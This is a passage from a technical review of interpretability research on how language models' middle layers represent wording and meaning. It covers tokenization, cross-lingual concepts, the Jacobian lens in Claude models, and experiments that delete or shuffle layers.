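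"Erasure" also suggests a bigger loss than the probes can show. They show only that the spelling becomes harder to read linearly at one position. "Star" can still be read from the vector at its own position, and later layers can access it through attention. If the injectivity theorem holds, the layer as a whole still determines the prompt.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2025) found that when a tokenizer splits a word, models combine the pieces into a whole-word representation at the word's last token, mainly in the early and middle layers. They did this even with typos and arbitrary splits, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term "detokenization" for this process to a 2022 study by Elhage et al., which found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word the tokenizer had split into "Libert"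 and "arian".

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) changed the activations rather than only probing them. They split words that are normally one token into two and compared the vector at the end of the split word with the vector of the intact word. They call the cosine similarity of these vectors near the end of the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B) canonicity. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gave a canonicity of 0.91, but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gave 0.48.

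Such failures affect the model's predictions. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet" next, as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

The splits "po-or" and "err-or" share their second token, so any difference at that position must come from the first token. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much closer the result came to "poor". Copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0) closed 53% of the gap on average. For ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same kind of change closed only about 6%.

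For pairs that share their first token instead, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", patching attention closed 1% of the gap and patching the MLP closed 53%. Attention thus brings over information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with information about the second.

Across twelve models, the process occurred mainly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. It took one to five layers in models that encode positions by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. The tests cover only words that also exist as single tokens, because other words have no single-token version to compare against.

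Here the model does combine token features into something less tied to how the word is split into tokens, because "poor" and "po-or" end up with similar vectors. But the result represents a particular word, not a concept shared with its synonyms and translations, and the model has mostly built it before the middle layers begin.

### Wording and meaning in the same layers

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests the trade-off between wording and meaning. It covers Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained version and one further trained to follow instructions. It also covers two embedding models, which developers train to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. These are Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, a version of Gemma 3 12B with full attention, so every token can attend to the whole text instead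 of only to what came before.

Their first test used triplets of sentences. For example:

- The original is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes".
- The paraphrase is "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes".
- The distractor is "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes".

At each layer, Rizwan and colleagues turned every sentence into one vector, scaled it to length 1 and measured the distances between the vectors in each triplet. They counted a triplet as a success if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. With random distances, one triplet in three would be a success. They ran 125,000 comparisons on CounterFact, where the distractor is about a different person or place, and also used 4,752 image captions like the one above, from the SugarCrepe++ collection.

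Shared words caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions performed almost identically up to about the middle layer, after which the instruction-tuned ones improved faster. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact but still performed poorly on captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation.

Part of this difficulty comes from how decoder-only models work. No token can attend to later ones, so the vectors for "People standing near a table with" are the same in the original and the distractor at every layer. If each word is one token, six of the nine vectors in the average are identical. Using only the last token avoids this, but it often gave similar results on the captions and clearly worse ones on CounterFact.

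For the second test, Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to identify the token at every position of Wikipedia text. The probe applies a matrix and an offset to the layer's vector at that position, then compares the result with every token's original embedding by cosine similarity. This tests whether the layer still contains a linearly transformed copy of the embedding. Feucht and colleagues asked a broader question, because their probes could learn a new direction for each token.

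The third test scored each layer's sentence vectors on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Some tasks compare vectors directly, for example to rank documents by similarity to a query, while others train a simple classifier. The table summarizes the results by depth and includes matrix-based entropy, which Rizwan and colleagues measured the same way as Skean and colleagues.

| Measure | Before the middle | Around 40–60% of depth | After the middle |
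|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Easy to read, then harder | Hardest to read | Partly recovers, then fades near the output |
| Classification, pair classification, retrieval, sentence similarity | Improve | Dip or stall | Recover and usually peak in the last few layers |
| Reranking | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Clustering | Improves unevenly | Improves unevenly | Improves unevenly |
| Entropy within a prompt | Falls | Low, starting to rise | Rises |

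Token identity (first row) and meaning (second row) are both hard to read around the middle layers. In later layers, meaning becomes easier to read and token identity partly recovers. If the model exchanged wording for meaning, meaning should instead become easier to read where token identity becomes harder to read. The dip in meaning is probably shallow in some models, since Rizwan and colleagues write in one place that semantic signals degrade in the middle layers and in another that they stay nearly constant.

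The late recovery of token identity also differs from the result of Voita and colleagues, whose small next-token model steadily lost information about the current token with depth. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports a result closer to theirs. It matched each vector to the nearest token embedding, without training a probe, and found that the matches became unreliable from about layer 8 onwards. Some of the difference may arise because a trained probe can undo a linear transformation and a nearest-embedding lookup cannot.

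Shared words caused the most errors on the triplet test at around the same depth where the probes were worst at identifying words. These results are compatible because a probe has to pick one token out of an entire vocabulary, while the triplet test only measures which vectors are close. If a layer scrambled every word by a fixed rule, sentences with the same words would still get similar vectors, even though no linear probe could identify the words. A layer can therefore be insensitive to meaning even when a probe can't read the wording from it.

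### Whether low entropy explains the dip

The dip around 40–60% of the model's depth occurs where entropy reaches its minimum and starts to rise again. Rizwan and colleagues describe the model there as "maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful". They suggest that the later expansion matters more for meaning than the compression does.

In KaLM, the full-attention model, entropy stays roughly constant with depth, yet a similar valley appeared, so low entropy can't be the valley's only cause. However, Rizwan and colleagues report that scores in the embedding models stayed flat or rose slowly through this region before rising sharply, which is more of a plateau than a dip. KaLM is also a single model, and if its developers started from Gemma's trained weights, the pattern may come from that decoder-only model.

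The method of summarizing a sentence as a single vector could also produce a dip. For the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors at all positions, and their formula doesn't exclude the first. Suppose two sentences have no words in common but have the same first vector, of length 1,000, and each has nine other vectors of length 1, all at right angles to the first and to each other. Their averages would have a cosine similarity of 0.99999. Distances between texts would then depend on tiny differences, and a long paraphrase would move away from a short original because it adds more small vectors to the large one. The massive activation would lower both the entropy and the scores, and neither would be strong evidence of how the model represents meaning.

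This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the evidence doesn't involve averaging. The embedding models used the last token, and Rizwan and colleagues trained probes on single token vectors in Gemma 3 12B to identify a word's sense, such as whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one. Accuracy again fell at intermediate depths and then partly recovered, though the later layers did no better than the early ones. Repeating the sentence tests without the first position would show how much of the dip remains.

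### Why other studies favour the middle layers

Skean and colleagues tested language models on 32 tasks from MTEB, a text-embedding benchmark, and found that some middle layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the same tasks on larger models. The best scores came from layers between 25% and 75% of the model's depth and were 10% to 20% higher than those of early and late layers.

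Beating the last layer is easy, however, because the last layer specializes in predicting the next token. A hypothetical model might score 62 at 30% of its depth, 55 at 50%, 64 at 90% and 54 at the last layer. The layer at 30% beats the last one by 8 points, and even the layer at 50%, where the score dips, beats it by 1. Skean and colleagues' main finding would hold for this model despite the dip. A broad range such as 25–75% of depth can also contain a dip, particularly when scores are averaged over many tasks.

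The studies differ on whether the best layer is near the middle or the end. None of the models that Rizwan and colleagues tested layer by layer appears in the other two studies. Skean and colleagues tested Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, among others, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested two Pythia models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B. Some of Rizwan and colleagues' models had extra training that favours later layers. Instruction tuning mostly improved the second half of the layers, and developers train embedding models so that their final output represents meaning well. But the extra training doesn't explain the late peaks in the pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

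The choice of tasks explains only part of the difference. Of the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues used, ten involve clustering or reranking, where Rizwan and colleagues found no dip, and none involves retrieval, where Rizwan and colleagues did find one. But at least ten datasets appear in both studies, including tests of sentence similarity and of classifying bank customers' questions. Running the same models on these shared datasets, with the same method of summarizing sentences, would settle the matter with fairly little compute.

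In conference slides from July 2025, Skean and colleagues made a stronger claim about decoder-only models, "Low Entropy = High Performance", which is harder to reconcile with the dip. They recommended using the layer with the lowest entropy, which they said improved scores by 5% to 10% without any training. If Rizwan and colleagues are right, that gain could still be real, provided the last layer was even worse than the lowest-entropy layer. But the general claim would be false, because the lowest-entropy layers in their newer study were among the weaker ones.

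The evidence for the equation is also thin. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, lower entropy was strongly related to higher task scores. But both curves bend in the middle, and any two such curves will be correlated across a couple of dozen layers, whatever the cause. Three other measures were particularly strongly related to performance. Two are based on whether a text with typos keeps a similar vector, and the third on how sharply the vectors turn from one token to the next.

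Skean and colleagues measured two versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had converted into embedding models. Both were better than the original at giving similar vectors to differently corrupted copies of the same text, but one had higher entropy than the original and the other had lower entropy. This comparison also shows that representations can improve in this way whether entropy rises or falls.

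### Reading the next token

Scores for generating text change across the layers differently from scores for embedding it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured perplexity at each layer on Wikipedia text using the logit lens, which treats each layer as if it were the last. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models it improved most sharply in the last 15% of the layers.

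The difference also appears within a single dataset, ARC Easy, which contains multiple-choice science questions. The accuracy of trained linear probes peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth and then declined. Logit lens accuracy barely rose until about halfway through the model and then climbed towards the end. So a linear probe can extract information that helps to answer the question before the model has put the answer into a form that the unembedding can use.

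Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the logit lens curve could be flat because the middle layers encode predictions in a different format. They used the tuned lens, which translates each layer's vectors with a learned linear map and offset before reading them. The layer-by-layer pattern was about the same for the two Pythia models and Llama 3 8B, so a simple difference in format doesn't explain why the answers appear late.

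The decline in the trained probes' scores also needs caution, because part of it may reflect how the probes were trained rather than the model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained every probe for a single pass through the data with the same learning rate, but vectors differ greatly in length between layers, which affects how fast a probe learns.

These scores don't show whether the model relies on wording when it produces an answer. Rizwan and colleagues tested this indirectly by editing facts in Llama 3 8B. They made 2,000 edits in sequence with AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen prompt. Then they checked prompts about other subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same. The model's top prediction changed in 56.6% of cases when these prompts used the wording of the edited prompt, and in 49.3% when they asked for the same facts in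 different words. Many predictions changed in both cases, but the difference of about seven points suggests that shared wording still affects the model's output.

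## Concepts that survive a change of wording or language

Shared words affect a model's answers and the distances between its sentence vectors, so a fair test of abstraction should change all the words and keep only the meaning or the pattern. If a layer represents an abstract concept, its vectors before and after the change should still have something in common.

A layer can pass this test in two ways. Suppose it represents "dog", "cat" and their French translations, "chien" and "chat", with two numbers each:

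| Word | Concept replaces language | Concept sits beside language |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| chien | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| cat | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| chat | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

In both columns, a probe trained to tell dogs from cats in English works perfectly in French, but only the first column fits the bottleneck account. To tell the two apart, researchers also have to check whether a probe can still identify the input language, or whether later layers still use that information.

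### One pattern in two vocabularies

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, wrote the same symbolic patterns in two vocabularies with no words in common. The pattern ABBA became "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they repeated the tests on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

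Their first measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each vocabulary, they made a table of the similarities between every pair of sequences, using the vectors at the last position. They then compared the two tables, $K$ and $L$:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\;\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

HSIC centres the two tables, multiplies matching entries and sums the products, so CKA works like a cosine similarity between tables. CKA is 1 if the sequences are arranged the same way in both vocabularies.

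CKA rose in the middle layers, but that is only weak evidence that the vocabulary has disappeared. In both columns of the dog and cat table, the distance between "dog" and "cat" equals the distance between "chien" and "chat", so both give a CKA of 1. Three of the patterns in this test had three words (ABA, ABB and AAB) and three had four (ABAB, ABBA and ABBB), so a layer that represented only the number of words would also score 1.

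The second test avoids the problem of length. Zhang and colleagues used six patterns of four words, with 20 sequences per pattern in each vocabulary. Each sequence contained two complete examples of the pattern, followed by the first three words of a third. They trained a linear probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. Guessing would be right one time in six. The six patterns have only three different beginnings, so a probe that used only the arrangement of the last three words would be right half the time. Higher accuracy requires information from the earlier examples about which word should come next.

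This probe transferred best in the middle layers. A second probe, used to identify the last visible word, did worse at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about tokens into rules that don't depend on the vocabulary.

The transfer result is good evidence of abstraction over vocabulary, though a pattern of repeated words is a much simpler thing than a meaning shared by paraphrases. The result for the visible word is weaker evidence that surface detail disappears, because both probes read only what a layer adds to the residual stream:

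$$\Delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$. If a layer adds no information about the word "dog", the word can't be read from $\Delta_l$, but it can still be in the stream from an earlier layer. The drop therefore suggests that the middle layers add less information about the current word, but it doesn't show whether they also remove information that was already there.

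### Low dimension on a different text

Zhang and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, which they take as a sign that the rules are compact. The low dimension and the transferable rules appeared at similar depths, but they measured dimension on 50 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, rather than on the symbolic patterns. They let the model write up to 30 tokens in answer to each problem, then pooled the last-position vectors from every step into one cloud per layer, with at most 1,500 points.

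The choice of vectors may also explain why they found a fall where Cheng and colleagues, who used unrelated texts, found a peak. Each vector in the GSM8K cloud shares its answer with up to 29 others, and the estimator used each vector's 20 nearest neighbours. All 20 could come from the same answer, so the estimate may describe how the model's state changes as it writes one solution rather than how it distinguishes different problems.

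### The heads behind the rules

To find the components responsible, Zhang and colleagues scored every attention head by how its activity related to that of other heads. They ran ten GSM8K problems and recorded the length of each head's output vector at each generated token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two lengths together carry about the pair's lengths one token later.

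They then split this information into parts. Redundant information is available from either head alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together, just as you need to see both coins to know whether they match. A head scored high for composition if the information it shared with others was synergistic and remained synergistic at the next step, and high for preservation if the information was redundant and remained redundant.

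In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the highest composition scores relative to preservation were mostly in the middle layers. These heads began earlier in Qwen3-4B, covered a wider range of layers in Qwen3-14B, and alternated with preservation heads in Llama. In Gemma, the pattern was noisy.

Zhang and colleagues then removed heads one after another and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the composition heads first, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and slowest when they removed the preservation heads first. They report the same order for all five models. They also skipped whole layers, or subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later one, and found that the middle layers had the largest effect on what later layers computed.

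The composition heads clearly matter for solving mathematics problems, but it's less clear that they matter because they form abstractions. The score uses only the length of a head's output, not its content. Composition heads also cluster at certain depths, so removing them first concentrates the damage there, whereas random removal spreads it over the model. Removing other heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. Nobody has tested whether rules still transfer between vocabularies once the composition heads are gone, which would test the link to abstraction more directly.

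### Tasks that a model infers from examples

A model can also pick up a rule from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "a → b, b → c, c →", it should continue with "d". Given "a → A, b → B, c →", it should continue with "C". Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, asked how similar the vectors at the last arrow are when the task stays the same and the examples change. For two tasks, their measure is

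$$\text{TDNV} = \frac{\text{var}_1 + \text{var}_2}{2\,\lVert \bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_2 \rVert^2}$$

where $\text{var}_1$ is the spread of the vectors for task 1 around their average $\bar{h}_1$. For more tasks, they add up this ratio over all pairs. A low value means that prompts for the same task have similar vectors and prompts for different tasks have different ones.

Jiang and colleagues used five tasks with letters and five with lists, with 100 prompts per task and 15 examples per prompt. The measure fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and the state-space model Mamba. The curve was flat in an untrained model, and the dip deepened during training.

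The researchers copied the task vector at the last arrow into a prompt without any examples. The model performed the task most accurately when the vector came from the layer with the lowest value, which was the most compressed layer. Averaging the vectors from many prompts for the same task worked even better than using a vector from a single prompt, so what the prompts have in common defines the task.

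Of the measurements called compression, this one comes closest to measuring abstraction, because it compares inputs that share a rule with inputs that don't. It also appears to be independent of the compression valley, since Skean and colleagues found hardly any fall in entropy in Mamba, while Jiang and colleagues found the same dip in Mamba as in transformers.

Even so, their ratio can fall without any contraction. If the spread within each task is 1 and the averages are 2 apart, the ratio is 0.25. If the averages are 4 apart in the next layer and the spread is still 1, the ratio drops to about 0.06.

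A layer can also have a low value without having dropped surface detail. In the letter tasks, the final letter before the arrow was the same in every prompt, so it adds nothing to the spread even if the vector contains it. The later layers need that letter to produce an answer, and they can still get it from the letter's position through attention.

### From French to Chinese, with English in between

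Translation changes nearly all the words but keeps most of the meaning. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, to translate French, German and Russian words into Chinese, with four solved examples in the prompt. They also had the model repeat a Chinese word or fill in a missing one. They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could use the logit lens to read the probability of the Chinese answer and of its English equivalent at every layer.

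On the translation and missing-word tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. This happened in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the stages for translation in the largest model.

| Layers (of 80) | Relative depth | Entropy of the predictions | Token energy | Most likely language |
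|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Up to 50% | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

One could conclude that Llama 2 translates into English first. Wendler and colleagues disagree, and their reason is in the column for token energy. This measures how far a vector $h$ points towards the vectors $u_t$ that the unembedding uses to score tokens:

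$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over pairs of tokens}}$$

An energy of 20% means that the average squared cosine between the vector and the token vectors is 4% of the average between two tokens. Most of the vector therefore has no effect on the scores and can't be read with the logit lens.

A representation that isn't specific to any language could still look English through this lens. Suppose the vector for the idea of a flower gives the English word a score of 5 and the Chinese word a score of 3. The difference of 2 makes the English word about seven times as likely, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words because English dominated the training data.

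Their account differs from the bottleneck account in what the middle layers keep. They suggest that the vectors there contain information about the context and the target language as well as the concept, and that the last ten layers discard whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. The middle layers would then hold more information than the output. However, the space is an interpretation of these curves, and Wendler and colleagues say they have limited understanding of its structure.

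How the text splits into tokens may also affect whether the model passes through English. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English version, while for German, French and Russian words the English version still rose first. All of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

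### Moving a concept without its language

The logit lens cannot show whether a model uses the English-looking representation, so later studies changed the activations to find out. Wu et al. (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that models represent different languages, code, images and sound in one shared space in their intermediate layers, and that this space can be read through the model's dominant language. They found that intervening in that space using one type of input predictably changed the model's output for another.

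Dumas et al. (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took vectors from one translation prompt and inserted them into another. They could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other. Inserting an average over several source languages improved the translation. If the vectors held a concept only as a French or German word, averaging them should have blurred it. The model must also represent the output language separately, since the experimenters could change it alone. The second column of the dog and cat table shows this arrangement.

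In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey et al. traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. All three versions activated the same features for smallness and for opposites, along with features specific to each language. Replacing the features for "small" with ones for "hot" made the model produce the word for "cold" in each language. The languages shared the most features in the middle layers, and they shared more in this model than in a smaller one.

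Larger models may not always share more concepts between languages. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes that large models have more neurons for particular languages and may therefore work in a separate space for each. This would make their answers inconsistent between languages and limit how well knowledge transfers. Both views could be true, because a model could share common concepts and still store many facts in a form tied to one language.

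### Counting features by language

A count of SAE features shows both kinds in the same layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, with about 131,000 features at each layer. They recorded how often each feature fired in 15 languages.

Andrylie and colleagues counted a feature only if, in at least one language, it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts. They assigned it to that language and to any other in which it fired at least half as often as in the language where it fired most. For example, a feature that fires on 20% of French tokens, 12% of Spanish tokens and 1% of tokens in other languages belongs to both French and Spanish.

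Of about two million features, 540 each belonged to only one language. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, as were the features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Gemma 2's single-language features showed a similar trend.

Suppressing the single-language features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them could shift the output towards that language.

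Andrylie and colleagues see this as support for the view that early layers turn words into a shared meaning and late layers turn that meaning back into words. If so, we would also expect many language-specific features in the very first layers, where the vectors still represent words of a particular language. The study found few there, perhaps because its criteria were strict. A feature for the French word "maison" is specific to French, but it would not be counted because it fires on fewer than 10% of French tokens.

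The same criteria exclude most concepts, because no feature for photosynthesis or grief fires on a tenth of all tokens in any language. The counts cover only very common features, and one example in the paper responds to numbers, dates, conjunctions and punctuation in formal English. Some of the widely shared features could also respond to surface text rather than meaning, since many languages use the same digits and commas. So the counts support a gradual move from shared to language-specific processing, but provide little evidence about where a model represents particular concepts.

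### A small set of concepts that a model can name

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once.

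Their method, the Jacobian lens, corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the last one. Suppose one slightly changes the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at later ones. The lens averages this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

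$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying the unembedding by $J_\ell$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to mention spiders now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as everything that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

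The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The lens itself could be part of the reason, since a single matrix has to stand in for more layers there. In the last few layers, the readouts switched to the next token. In between, they often contained terms that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the readout at about 71% of the depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on the work, also places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with one of the team before publication.

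### How much of a layer these concepts occupy

The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of its variance. The code is compact because few directions are active at a time, not because it has few dimensions. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the directions together may cover the whole space.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part matters by exchanging one concept for another. They measured a vector's components along the two concepts' directions, swapped the two values and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

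They then represented each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from suitable prompts, and split this average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. For the unspoken steps, such as the spider, the prompts implied the same concept in different words. The table compares swaps of each part in two tests. In one, the model had to reason through an unspoken step, and in the other it had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it.

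| What they swapped | New answer comes first (reasoning) | New item in the top five (naming) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 60% | 88% |
| Part inside the J-space | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The part inside the J-space held only about 10–15% of the variance in the first test and 6–7% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. Measurements of variance, including the spectrum and the entropy, could therefore miss the part of the layer that this kind of reasoning depends on.

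A model can also use a single direction to answer different questions about a concept. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and a model may represent small numbers in some other way.

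### What happens to the original language

One example from Gurnee and colleagues updates the Llama 2 result with a Claude model more than two years newer. When they asked it in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the readout from the intermediate layers included the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping these two English directions for "long" and "longer" changed the output from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long", so the English-looking representation was part of how the model reached its answer. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout, as a concept separate from the meaning.

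Another experiment shows most clearly that a concept can exist alongside the surface text without replacing it. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar for eight passages.

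The model therefore had at least two representations of the language. One was a concept it used to identify the language and reason about it, and the other guided its grammar and word choice. Changing the concept left the other representation intact. If the middle layers had replaced the surface details with the concept, the model should have continued in French.

The length of a line gave a similar result, with the concept appearing only when the task required it. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at many positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

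Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, so that the removal would target its reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally without its J-space but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". It could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar.

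This intervention removes concepts directly, so it can test whether the model depends on them but not how they arise. The lens finds directions by their effect on later words, and such a direction could come from merging many token features, combining a few of them, or a fact stored in an MLP.

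## What happens when middle layers are removed or altered

Suppressing particular concepts can show whether a model depends on them. Removing or rearranging whole layers is a cruder test. A model without one of its middle layers usually makes almost the same predictions. But the residual stream carries information past a missing layer, so most of this evidence does little to establish whether everything the output needs must pass through the middle layers in compressed form.

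### Deleting or swapping one layer

Researchers delete a layer by setting its update to zero, so that the next layer receives the residual stream unchanged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The altered models' most likely next token matched the original model's 72–95% of the time.

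The first and last layers were the exceptions. Deleting the first layer or swapping it with its neighbour badly damaged every model, leaving it very uncertain about the next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one, so their exact order seems to matter less than having both.

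A newer model shows the same pattern. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Deleting an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while deleting a middle or late layer made almost no difference and sometimes raised accuracy slightly.

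### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on 16 models from five families, and proposed that a model works in four stages:

| Stage | Position | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combines tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Builds features for meaning | Probes for word meaning improve, but the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
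| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Rules out unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common than those that promote them |

"Ensembling" means that many neurons each contribute a little to the same prediction. In GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from such neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used groups of neurons did better than those that used any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. If contributions overlap in this way, the remaining layers can make up for much of what a deleted layer would have added.

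As in the bottleneck account, the stages run from tokens to meaning and back to tokens. But none of them requires the model to have fewer features in the middle, and during feature engineering the model adds features.

The evidence for that stage is also mixed. Lad and colleagues found that probes for a word's sense did best near the middle, but in the similar test on Gemma 3 12B described earlier, performance dipped at intermediate depths. Lad and colleagues say the boundaries between stages are approximate and that several stages can occur within one layer.

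### Skipping, shuffling and running layers side by side

Deleting one layer out of 32 is a mild change. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered whole ranges of middle layers in Llama 2 7B and in BERT-Large, a masked model with 24 layers. They kept the early and late layers as they were and did not retrain Llama. They tried the following changes, listed here from most to least harmful by typical benchmark score:

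- replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one
- skipping them
- running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results
- running them in reverse order
- running them in random order, or running them in parallel three times over, with each average as the next input

Replacing middle layers with copies of the central layer quickly reduced the models to chance performance, while the other changes caused a more gradual decline. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though each can work with input that other layers have left incomplete or processed in the wrong order.

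The parallel test bears most directly on whether concepts build up gradually from layer to layer. When all the middle layers receive the same input, none of them can use what another has added. If each layer turned slightly abstract features into slightly more abstract ones, running the layers in parallel should severely damage performance. On some benchmarks performance held up, so at least for those, much of what the middle layers do evidently doesn't depend on such a chain.

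However, repeating the parallel step, which lets every layer use what the others added in the previous round, improved the scores. The best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers running in parallel, which suggests that some layers need the results of others.

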